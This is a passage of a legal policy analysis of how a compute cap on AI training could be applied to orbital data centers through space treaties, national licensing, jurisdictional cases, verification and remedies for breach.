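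The government could also try to block a launch. If a payload needs no other licence, federal law lets the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, prevent its launch to protect public safety, national security or foreign policy interests. The government could argue that breaking a cap agreement would harm American foreign policy. But most orbital data centers will have an FCC licence, and it is unclear whether the power to block a launch covers features of a satellite that the FCC does not examine. The FAA's review also takes place before launch and gives the agency no continuing role in what the chips do.

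Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires the United States to authorize and supervise its companies' satellites. An FCC licence is a form of authorization, and the twice-yearly reports are a form of supervision, but both deal with the satellite as a source of radio signals and debris. Mondaq describes nearly a decade of attempts in Congress to pass a broader law on commercial space activities.

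### The Space Commerce Certification

An executive order of August 2025 directed the Commerce Department to propose how to authorize new kinds of space activity that existing rules do not clearly cover. In November 2026 the department began piloting a voluntary scheme, the Space Commerce Certification. It includes a presumption of approval, so officials need a reason to refuse a certificate, and a company does not have to prove that its project deserves one.

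A voluntary scheme has some practical advantages. Only Congress can give the department a general power to forbid activities in orbit, but the department can issue certificates while Congress debates. A company could show its certificate to investors, insurers or a foreign government that asked whether the United States had authorized the project under Article VI. Officials reading the applications would also learn about unusual satellites before launch.

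But the treaty requires states to authorize and supervise all private activities in space, and a voluntary certificate covers only the companies that ask for one. A company planning a forbidden training run would have good reason not to apply. Even if the department refused its application, the company could still launch with permission from the FAA and the FCC.

The grounds on which officials may overcome the presumption of approval matter more than the presumption itself. If officials could refuse or withdraw a certificate because a project violated American treaty obligations, they could take a cap agreement into account once the United States had joined one. But if they could consider only safety, debris and interference, a training satellite would be as easy to certify as any other. Either way, the certificate would have much more effect if other rules depended on it, for example if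 the FAA required one before launch or federal agencies bought computing only from certified satellites.

### Licensing in China and Europe

Since 2002, China has required a licence for civil space launch projects, including launches from Chinese territory and launches abroad of spacecraft that Chinese companies own. Separate rules from 2001 cover registration, and the industry ministry assigns radio frequencies. Like the US rules, these were written for launches and communications, long before anyone planned to train AI models in orbit.

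The Chinese government could probably add a limit on computing more easily. It has close ties to the companies and institutes involved, and its ministries can often impose new conditions without waiting for a statute. Zhejiang Lab's links to the provincial government may also make the Three-Body satellites partly a state activity. China would then be responsible for them even if Article VI is read narrowly, to cover only what a state does itself or controls. But other governments would have few ways to check independently whether China enforced a limit on its own satellites.

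In Europe an operator needs a licence from a national government. The French law described earlier, for instance, requires a French company to have permission to control a satellite, wherever it was launched. The Space Act that the European Commission proposed in June 2025 would set common rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental effects, and would also apply to foreign operators that offer services in the EU. It would regulate the satellite and the security of its systems, but not the size of the models that customers train on it.

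European companies are also further from building orbital data centers. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian satellite manufacturer, led ASCEND, a feasibility study for the European Commission that reported in 2024. ASCEND found that orbital data centers could reduce carbon emissions only if Europe developed a rocket with a tenth of the life-cycle emissions of current ones.

The EU has more influence over the finished model than over the satellite. Its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the training took place. A company that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model in orbit would have the same duties when it sold the model in Europe as one that trained its model in Texas. The Act would not prevent the training, and it would not apply if the company kept the model out of Europe.

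## Whether a compute cap can be applied through responsibility and registration

To stop a training run in orbit, a government needs both authority over the satellite or its operator and a rule to enforce. Space law provides much of the authority, but a cap agreement would have to provide the rule. Connecting the two takes five steps.

| Link | What existing law supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
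| A state joins a cap agreement | Nothing | The agreement |
| The agreement covers satellites under the state's jurisdiction or control | Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the state of registry jurisdiction and control | Wording that covers satellites |
| The state writes the cap into its licences | Article VI requires authorization | In many states, a law that lets a regulator limit computing |
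| The state supervises the operator | Article VI requires continuing supervision | Chip records, inspections before launch and a way to stop a run |
| The state answers to the other parties for a breach | Article VI and the general law of state responsibility | A procedure that works faster than a training run |

Governments can fill the gaps in licensing and supervision with their own laws, but the others require negotiation. No court or government has yet had to apply a cap in orbit, so any account of how the chain would work is inferred from the treaties and the published drafts.

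### Does the Outer Space Treaty already limit training?

A government would have little basis for avoiding the negotiation by arguing that the Outer Space Treaty already forbids dangerous training runs. None of the treaty's 17 articles mentions computing. Article VI requires states to assure that companies conform to "the present Treaty", so a state that permits a huge training run violates Article VI only if some other provision forbids the run. Article I requires states to use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but that phrase is too vague to set a limit in FLOP, and the FCC has already counted orbital AI computing as a benefit.

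Article III is a better candidate. It requires states to carry on their space activities "in accordance with international law", and a treaty is part of international law for the states that have joined it. If a member of a cap agreement let a company exceed the cap in orbit, it would arguably breach Article III as well as the agreement. Article VI would also require the state to make its companies comply, because it covers the provisions of the Outer Space Treaty, including Article III.

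This argument cannot extend a cap beyond the cap's own wording. If an agreement covered only data centers on a party's territory, a training run in orbit would not violate it, and Article III would not change that. The argument may also imply too much. If every treaty violation in space also violated the Outer Space Treaty, any of that treaty's 118 parties could complain about breaches of an agreement it had refused to join. Article III can be read more modestly, as confirming that international law applies in space without extending any rule beyond the states that accepted it. The choice between these readings matters little for a cap, because members could complain under the agreement itself.

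On either reading, Article III does not bind a state to the cap agreement if that state has not joined it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so the international law that a non-party must follow in space does not include the agreement. The 2023 draft treaty would take effect after two ratifications. If it bound non-parties, those two states could limit what all the others did in orbit.

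A cap could bind non-parties in two other ways. It could become customary law if states widely followed it in the belief that they had a legal duty to do so, but this is unlikely while leading AI developers train far above the proposed limits. The UN Security Council could also impose a cap, because the UN Charter requires members to carry out its binding decisions. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions the Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision.

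### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty contains the kind of specific rule that computing lacks. In the text published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, states undertake not to place in orbit objects carrying nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". Every party accepted this ban when it joined, and Article VI extends it to companies without any further agreement.

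A government might try to classify a dangerous AI model as a weapon of mass destruction, a term the treaty does not define. In 1948 a UN commission defined it to include future weapons with destructive effects comparable to those of the atomic bomb. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI that could destroy humanity, so a superintelligent system might qualify. But as a precaution, a compute cap also forbids much weaker models. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and governments do not treat it as a weapon of mass destruction. Also, a satellite built for training would carry only chips and data at launch.

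States could add a cap to the treaty by amendment. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, which would now take 60 states. Like a separate agreement, though, it would bind only the states that accept it. Scher and colleagues note that states have never formally amended the treaty and have instead negotiated new ones.

### How to word a cap so that it covers satellites

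Two arms control treaties offer different models. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, requires each party to prevent nuclear explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control", including in outer space. Applied to a cap, these words would cover every satellite on a party's register, and probably also any satellite that its government controlled but had not registered. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires each party to extend its criminal law to what its nationals do anywhere in the world. By July 2024, 131 parties (68 percent) had fully done so, according to *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024), a report from the OPCW, the organization that oversees the convention. But this duty covers only natural persons. A cap modelled on it would apply to a party's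 national who worked as an engineer for a foreign satellite company, but not to a company that operated abroad. An agreement that combined the two treaties' wording would cover both satellites and people, which would leave fewer gaps.

Neither wording clearly covers a foreign subsidiary. The law of the sea has a broader rule for deep seabed mining. It makes states responsible for companies that have their nationality or are "effectively controlled by them or their nationals" (quoted in the Centre for International Law's *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States*, 2019). Similar wording in a cap agreement would make a state responsible for a foreign subsidiary that its own company controlled.

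Seabed mining has also seen a form of registry shopping, again involving Tonga. A company needs a state to sponsor its mining, and in 2008 Tonga and Nauru each sponsored one, according to the American Society of International Law. Nauru later asked the International Seabed Authority to seek a legal opinion on sponsors' obligations. In 2011 judges of the law of the sea tribunal answered that sponsors must exercise due diligence, and that rich and poor states have the same basic duties. Otherwise, they reasoned, companies from rich countries might set up subsidiaries in poorer ones, hoping for lighter regulation. Holding all states to the same basic duties would also help a cap agreement, but only among the states that joined it.

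"Effective control" can also be hard to determine. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) reports that Gulf investors bought an estimated $15 billion to $17 billion of SpaceX's shares when the company went public, but notes that such investments do not by themselves give the investors control. An agreement would have to specify what counts as control, such as a majority of the votes or the power to appoint managers.

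### Case 1: operator, launch and registry in one party

Each of the four cases below uses six satellites with 70 H100s per satellite. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, the 420 chips would reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 69 days. The outcomes are inferences, because none of the treaties or drafts discusses such a case.

Suppose first that the operator is a company in a state party, and that the same state launched and registered the satellites. The cap binds this state under any of the wordings above. It can refuse the launch, revoke the licence, order the engineers to stop the run and prosecute them if they disobey. Its legal position is almost as strong as for a data center on land, although its inspectors cannot reach the machines.

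The state still needs a domestic rule. Project DISCO, a website of the American technology industry association CCIA, describes a general assumption in the United States that the rules for an activity on the ground also apply in space, but adds that many of them are impractical or unenforceable there. A statute that expressly applied the cap to satellites would avoid a dispute over that assumption. It would also have to name a regulator, because no American agency clearly licenses the computing done on satellites.

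This simple case covers the largest known project. SpaceX is an American company that launches its own rockets from American soil, and the Three-Body constellation has similarly close ties to China. If the United States and China joined a cap agreement, most of the orbital computing now planned would fall under it. The main risk would be that one of them chose not to enforce the cap against its own companies.

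### Case 2: a subsidiary in a non-party

A company in a state party could set up a subsidiary in a non-party state. The subsidiary would own the satellites, operate them from its own control room and buy a launch from a rocket company in another state party. The non-party state could register the satellites if it counts as having procured the launch.

The parent's home state has a duty to enforce the cap but may lack authority over the subsidiary, while the state of registry, which now has jurisdiction over the satellites, has no such duty. If the agreement forbids training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, the ban covers the parent but probably not the subsidiary. The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach would extend the ban to any citizens of the home state who worked for the subsidiary, and the seabed formula would extend it to the subsidiary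 itself.

The home state could still put pressure on the parent. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States, China and several other countries have laws that make companies hand over data wherever they store it. A similar law could require the parent to supply its subsidiary's training records or to stop paying for a forbidden run. This would work as long as the parent controlled the subsidiary. If the parent sold its shares in the subsidiary to foreigners after launch, the home state would lose most of its influence.

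The parties have a better opportunity at launch. Because the launching states must agree on which of them registers the satellites, a party that hosts the launch site could refuse to let a non-party do so, and either register them itself or refuse to allow the launch. Existing space law does not require this, but a cap agreement could forbid its parties to allow the launch of a large computing satellite unless a party will register it.

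The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop this scheme earlier, when the company tried to send the chips abroad, because members would normally refuse to transfer AI chips even to a company's own subsidiary in a country that has not joined. The 2023 draft has no comparable rule.

### Case 3: only the chips come from a party

Suppose the operator, launch site and registry are all in states outside the cap agreement, and the satellites' only connection to the agreement is that a company in a member state sold the chips. No state with authority over the satellites then has a duty to enforce the cap. The chip maker's state is not a launching state merely because a component came from its territory, and on the usual readings of Article VI, the training run is not one of its national activities.

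That state's best opportunity is before the sale, when it can refuse an export licence or grant one on condition that the buyer does not put the chips into orbit. It can punish a buyer who breaks the condition only if the buyer has staff or assets within its reach. It can also refuse to let the buyer have more chips, which matters because operators cannot repair satellites in orbit and have to replace them every few years.

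A chip maker could lease the chips instead of selling them, and under Article VIII it would still own them in orbit. But it could do little except sue for breach of the lease, unless it had a way to switch them off.

Scher and colleagues suggest a possible technical way to deal with states that leave the agreement. Manufacturers could build a lock into every new chip, so that the chip stopped working unless several governments regularly renewed its permission to operate. This would work equally well for satellites under a non-party's control. The operator could not keep a chip running by blocking a shutdown command, because the chip would stop by default. The locks would have to withstand a skilled owner with unlimited physical access before launch, and they would not affect older chips or chips made in non-party states.

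Without such locks, members could restrict trade with the operator, refuse to host its ground stations and keep it out of their markets. These steps are often lawful even against a state that has broken no rule. They might ruin a company that sold computing to foreign customers, but would harm a government project much less.

### Case 4: one run on three registers

In the last case, a company in a party rents out computing on all six satellites. Two are on its home state's register, two on another party's and two on a non-party's. The customer is a developer in a different non-party.

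If each state of registry counted only the computing on its own satellites, none would find a violation, because each pair of satellites would contribute about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the cap. An agreement therefore has to apply the cap to the whole run, wherever it takes place. The draft by Scher and colleagues implies this by defining a training run as a computational process, without reference to location. However, it forbids entities to "conduct" runs above the cap, and the rental company could argue that only its customer conducted this one. A better rule would also forbid supplying computing for a run above the cap.

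Stopping part of the run may not keep it under the cap. With a training method such as DiLoCo, in which groups of chips exchange results only occasionally, the run could continue on the remaining satellites. If one party switched off its two satellites at the start, the other four would reach the cap in about 103 days. If both parties did so, the non-party's two satellites would take about 207 days.

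The company's home state is in the best position to act, because its authority over the company covers what the company does with all six satellites. It could require the company to identify its customers, keep a total of the FLOP used to train each model, and stop before that total reached the cap. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on the design of space-based data centers, proposes software that might help. The software would check machine-readable legal rules before assigning work to a satellite, and keep records that reveal tampering. The rules discussed in the paper govern where data may go, but the same software could carry a running total of FLOP from one satellite to the next, as long as the company did not bypass it.

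Several states might be responsible for the same training run. Under Article 47 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, when several states are responsible for one wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible. Neither of the two parties to the cap could therefore avoid responsibility by blaming the other. States that are not parties would have broken no duty under the cap.

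| Case | Who has a duty to enforce the cap | Hold before launch | Hold after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everything in one party | That party | Licence, launch permission, inspection of the chips | Full authority over the company and the satellites |
| 2. Subsidiary and registry in a non-party | The parent's state, clearly for the parent and perhaps for the subsidiary; the launch state only if the agreement covers launches | Refusal of the chip transfer, launch or registry | Pressure on the parent and on citizens who work for the subsidiary |
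| 3. Only the chips from a party | No state with authority over the satellites; the chip maker's state if the agreement covers exports | Export licence, locks on the chips | Trade restrictions, refusal of new chips, locks if they work |
| 4. One run on three registers | The company's state and the other party with satellites on its register | Licence conditions on customers and records | Orders to the company for all six satellites; the other party can stop two |

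### What a licensing state could require

In every case the parties have the most influence before launch, the last time anyone can examine the chips by hand. A licensing state could have inspectors count the chips, record their serial numbers and seal the equipment. It could also require a separate command channel so the government could shut the chips down, and forbid the operator from transferring the satellite to a non-party's register. Article VI leaves states free to impose all these conditions but does not specifically require any of them.

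A state could also limit the hardware so that a training run above the cap would take too long. A licence could allow at most 16 H100-equivalents per satellite and forbid fast links between satellites. A satellite with that much hardware would need years to reach the cap. Limiting the links alone would not be enough, because a satellite with 70 H100s could exceed the cap by itself.

During operation, the regulator could first check how much chip time each job used. Even at its peak 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, one H100 would need about 5,800 days to reach the cap. A job that used fewer than 5,800 chip-days could not exceed it, so the regulator could focus on larger jobs. An operator might try to avoid scrutiny by stopping a run, saving the weights and continuing under another name. The records would therefore have to show which model each job changed and account for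 all the time the chips were working.

The regulator could check a sample of these records by repeating the jobs on identical chips on the ground, a method that Scher and colleagues suggest for ordinary data centers. Radio traffic would be less informative because, although a training run normally needs far more data than answering users' questions, an operator could load that data before launch. The Lowy Institute's *Data centres in space won't escape conflict on Earth* recommends that operators disclose details of their satellites, their orbits and the ground stations they depend on. The list of ground stations would show a regulator enforcing a cap which governments could interrupt an operator's commands, although interrupting them would not necessarily stop the chips.

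Applied literally to satellites, the draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit most orbital data centers. It requires that inspectors be able to physically reach any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and that they approve any run above 10²² FLOP while "physically present at the training facility". Inspectors could do neither for a satellite. The practical limit in orbit would therefore be 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the cap, unless the agreement's technical body made an exception. This is an inference from rules written for buildings, but the result may be sensible. A ban on large computing satellites would be easier to verify than a cap on training, because other states can see a satellite's solar panels but not what its chips are doing.

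### Visits and consultations

Other parties would want to check that the licensing state was meeting its obligations. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives them a right to visit facilities only "on the Moon and other celestial bodies". Article VI covers activities "in outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies", so the drafters evidently had wording that included Earth orbit and chose not to use it in Article XII. Article XII therefore cannot be read to cover satellites. A visit would also be of limited use, because a visitor could not tell a training run from inference by looking at the outside of a server.

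Article X is no substitute, because it only obliges states to consider requests from other parties to observe the flight of their space objects. The states must still agree on the terms, and watching a satellite fly does not reveal what it computes.

Consultations under Article IX depend on a risk of harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities in space. A constellation of a million satellites might well meet this test because of the risk of collisions, but a forbidden training run usually would not. If the developers planned to give the model control of other spacecraft, the case for consultation would be stronger. Even then, Article IX sets no deadline and gives no one a veto.

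A cap agreement could provide a faster procedure than Article IX, under which a government could still be arranging the first meeting when the training run ended. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. The six satellites in the example would complete about 7 percent of their training run in five days and 14 percent in ten, so either deadline would leave time to stop it.

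### What other states may do about a breach

When a state breaches the cap, the first step for the others is to demand that it stop the run. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out who may do so. If a breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, each of them counts as an injured state. The International Law Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example, because each state disarms on the understanding that the others will too. A cap agreement has the same structure, so a single forbidden run would probably injure every party. Under Article 48, even a party that did not count as injured could demand an end to the breach if the duty breached protects the group's collective interest.

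An injured state may then take countermeasures. According to the Commission's commentary in a United Nations document, their purpose is to make the other state comply, so punishment is not a sufficient reason for taking them. They must also be proportionate and as reversible as possible. Before taking them, the injured state must normally call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

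A party could, for instance, suspend a treaty under which it hosts the other state's ground stations. Jamming the satellites' radio signals would be riskier. It would ordinarily violate the ITU's rules against harmful interference, so the injured party would have to justify it as a countermeasure. It could also backfire, because the chips would keep training and the operator might no longer be able to send the command to stop. Jamming could delay delivery of the finished weights, but not if the operator sent them by laser or ran the model in orbit.

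These remedies would be available against the party in the first case and both parties in the fourth. They would also be available against the parent's state in the second case if the agreement made that state answer for the subsidiary. They would not be available against non-parties in any of the cases.

### Leaving the treaties

A state that only wanted to escape a compute cap would not need to leave the Outer Space Treaty, although Article XVI allows it to do so on one year's notice without stating a reason. It could leave the cap agreement instead. Article III would then no longer require it to comply with the cap, and it could remain in the Outer Space Treaty and keep jurisdiction over its satellites.

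The notice period in the cap agreement is therefore the one that matters. The Partial Test Ban Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the same test but requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must still obey the cap. Once the notice expired, six satellites already in orbit could complete a training run in ten weeks.

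The draft's rule that a departing state must give up or disable its large clusters might not prevent this, because it refers to removing them "from its territory" and a satellite is not on any state's territory. Another sentence, which requires the state to cooperate so that it can no longer train dangerous systems, would probably cover satellites. An agreement meant to apply in orbit should expressly require a departing state to disable the chips, bring the satellites down or transfer them to a party that can control them.

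### Is there a legal vacuum?

Several commentators argue that the law does little to regulate orbital data centers. Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, calls them "Legal Ghost Ships" in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) and argues that audits, subpoenas and government kill switches cannot reach them. LaRivee and Petit concede that governments are responsible for satellites, but they see no legal framework for the data on board and warn of a "tax haven for data". The American law firm Jones Walker argues that the space treaties were meant for physical harms and state actors. According to a commentary in Power Magazine, the treaties cover hardware but not data.

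Other lawyers disagree. Lupi and de Sá e Frade write that orbital data centers operate in a physical vacuum "but not in a regulatory vacuum", and Mondaq's *Off World Compute, Earthly Laws* describes the law on satellites as "relatively well established". Both sides mainly discuss privacy, data ownership and commercial risk, so applying their arguments to a compute cap is a further inference.

The claim of a vacuum is wrong in the first case, because the company has offices, staff and a licence in a state that can subpoena its records and order it to switch off the chips. Sharma also assigns the duty of supervision to the launching state, but Article VI assigns it to the "appropriate State Party", which may be the operator's home state. The argument about hardware leaves out the fact that Article VI covers "activities" in space, which include running a computer on a satellite.

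The second and fourth cases give the critics more support. Every satellite and every company is under some state's authority, but not every state with authority has a duty to use it. The third case comes closest to a vacuum because the non-parties have not consented to the cap. They can still regulate the satellites if they choose, and most states with satellites remain subject to the Outer Space Treaty.

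Sharma is right that no regulator can board a satellite to audit it. He proposes that international law require "observer algorithms" in the hardware to prove compliance. His proposal is meant for privacy laws, but it could also help enforce a cap in the first and fourth cases, where a party licenses the operator. It would not help in the third unless the chips had the monitoring built in.

The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* proposes a moratorium on large orbital data centers until states have agreed on an inclusive international framework, mainly to stop companies from a few rich countries from filling the most accessible orbits. A moratorium would also prevent large training runs in orbit, and states could verify it by watching launches. Its weakness, as with a cap in the third case, is that non-parties could ignore it.

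### The "digital flag state" proposal

Joseph Yaffe, the chief operating officer and chief legal officer of the space company Aetherflux, wants regulators to extend the idea of a ship's flag to the data on a satellite. He sets out three principles in Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026):

- For data privacy and export control, a satellite licensed in the United States would count as American soil.
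- Other countries' data sovereignty laws would apply only at the ground stations where data enters or leaves orbit.
- Passing over a country would not bring the data under that country's laws.

To qualify, operators would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Yaffe aims to give banks and other customers one predictable set of rules and does not discuss limits on training.

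In the first case, his proposal would add little to a cap, because Article VIII already gives the state of registry jurisdiction over the satellite, and the state also has authority over the company. The proof that the hardware is untampered would still be useful, since a regulator could rely on it when checking training records.

In the second case the proposal could do harm. It would make data in orbit subject "only to the flag state". If governments applied that rule to training as well, the non-party's law would govern the run, and the parent company's home state could not apply its own. A company could then escape the cap by choosing a lenient registry. Existing law is better here because Article VIII does not make the state of registry's jurisdiction exclusive. Even the *Lotus* judgment, which compared a ship on the high seas to its flag state's territory, allowed another state to prosecute.

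The law of the sea also gives flag states duties that Yaffe's proposal lacks. In 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered foreign ships that fished illegally off West Africa. According to a summary of the *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC*, a flag state must take the necessary measures, including enforcement, to make its ships obey the coastal states' fishing laws. This applied even to flag states outside the regional fisheries commission that had requested the opinion. But those flag states had already accepted the coastal states' rights over fish in their waters by joining the Convention on the Law of the Sea. No state has comparable rights over a part of Earth orbit, so the ruling is weak support for requiring a state to enforce a compute cap it hasn't joined.

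In the third case a digital flag would confirm the non-party's authority over the satellites. In the fourth it would divide one training run among three legal systems. Yaffe's controls at the ground stations would not catch the exchanges between satellites, which would travel by laser without passing through the stations. Parties could still use those controls differently, by forbidding ground stations on their territory to receive weights from a run that exceeded the cap. That ban would apply wherever the satellites were registered, but an operator could avoid it by sending the weights to a ground station in a non-party.
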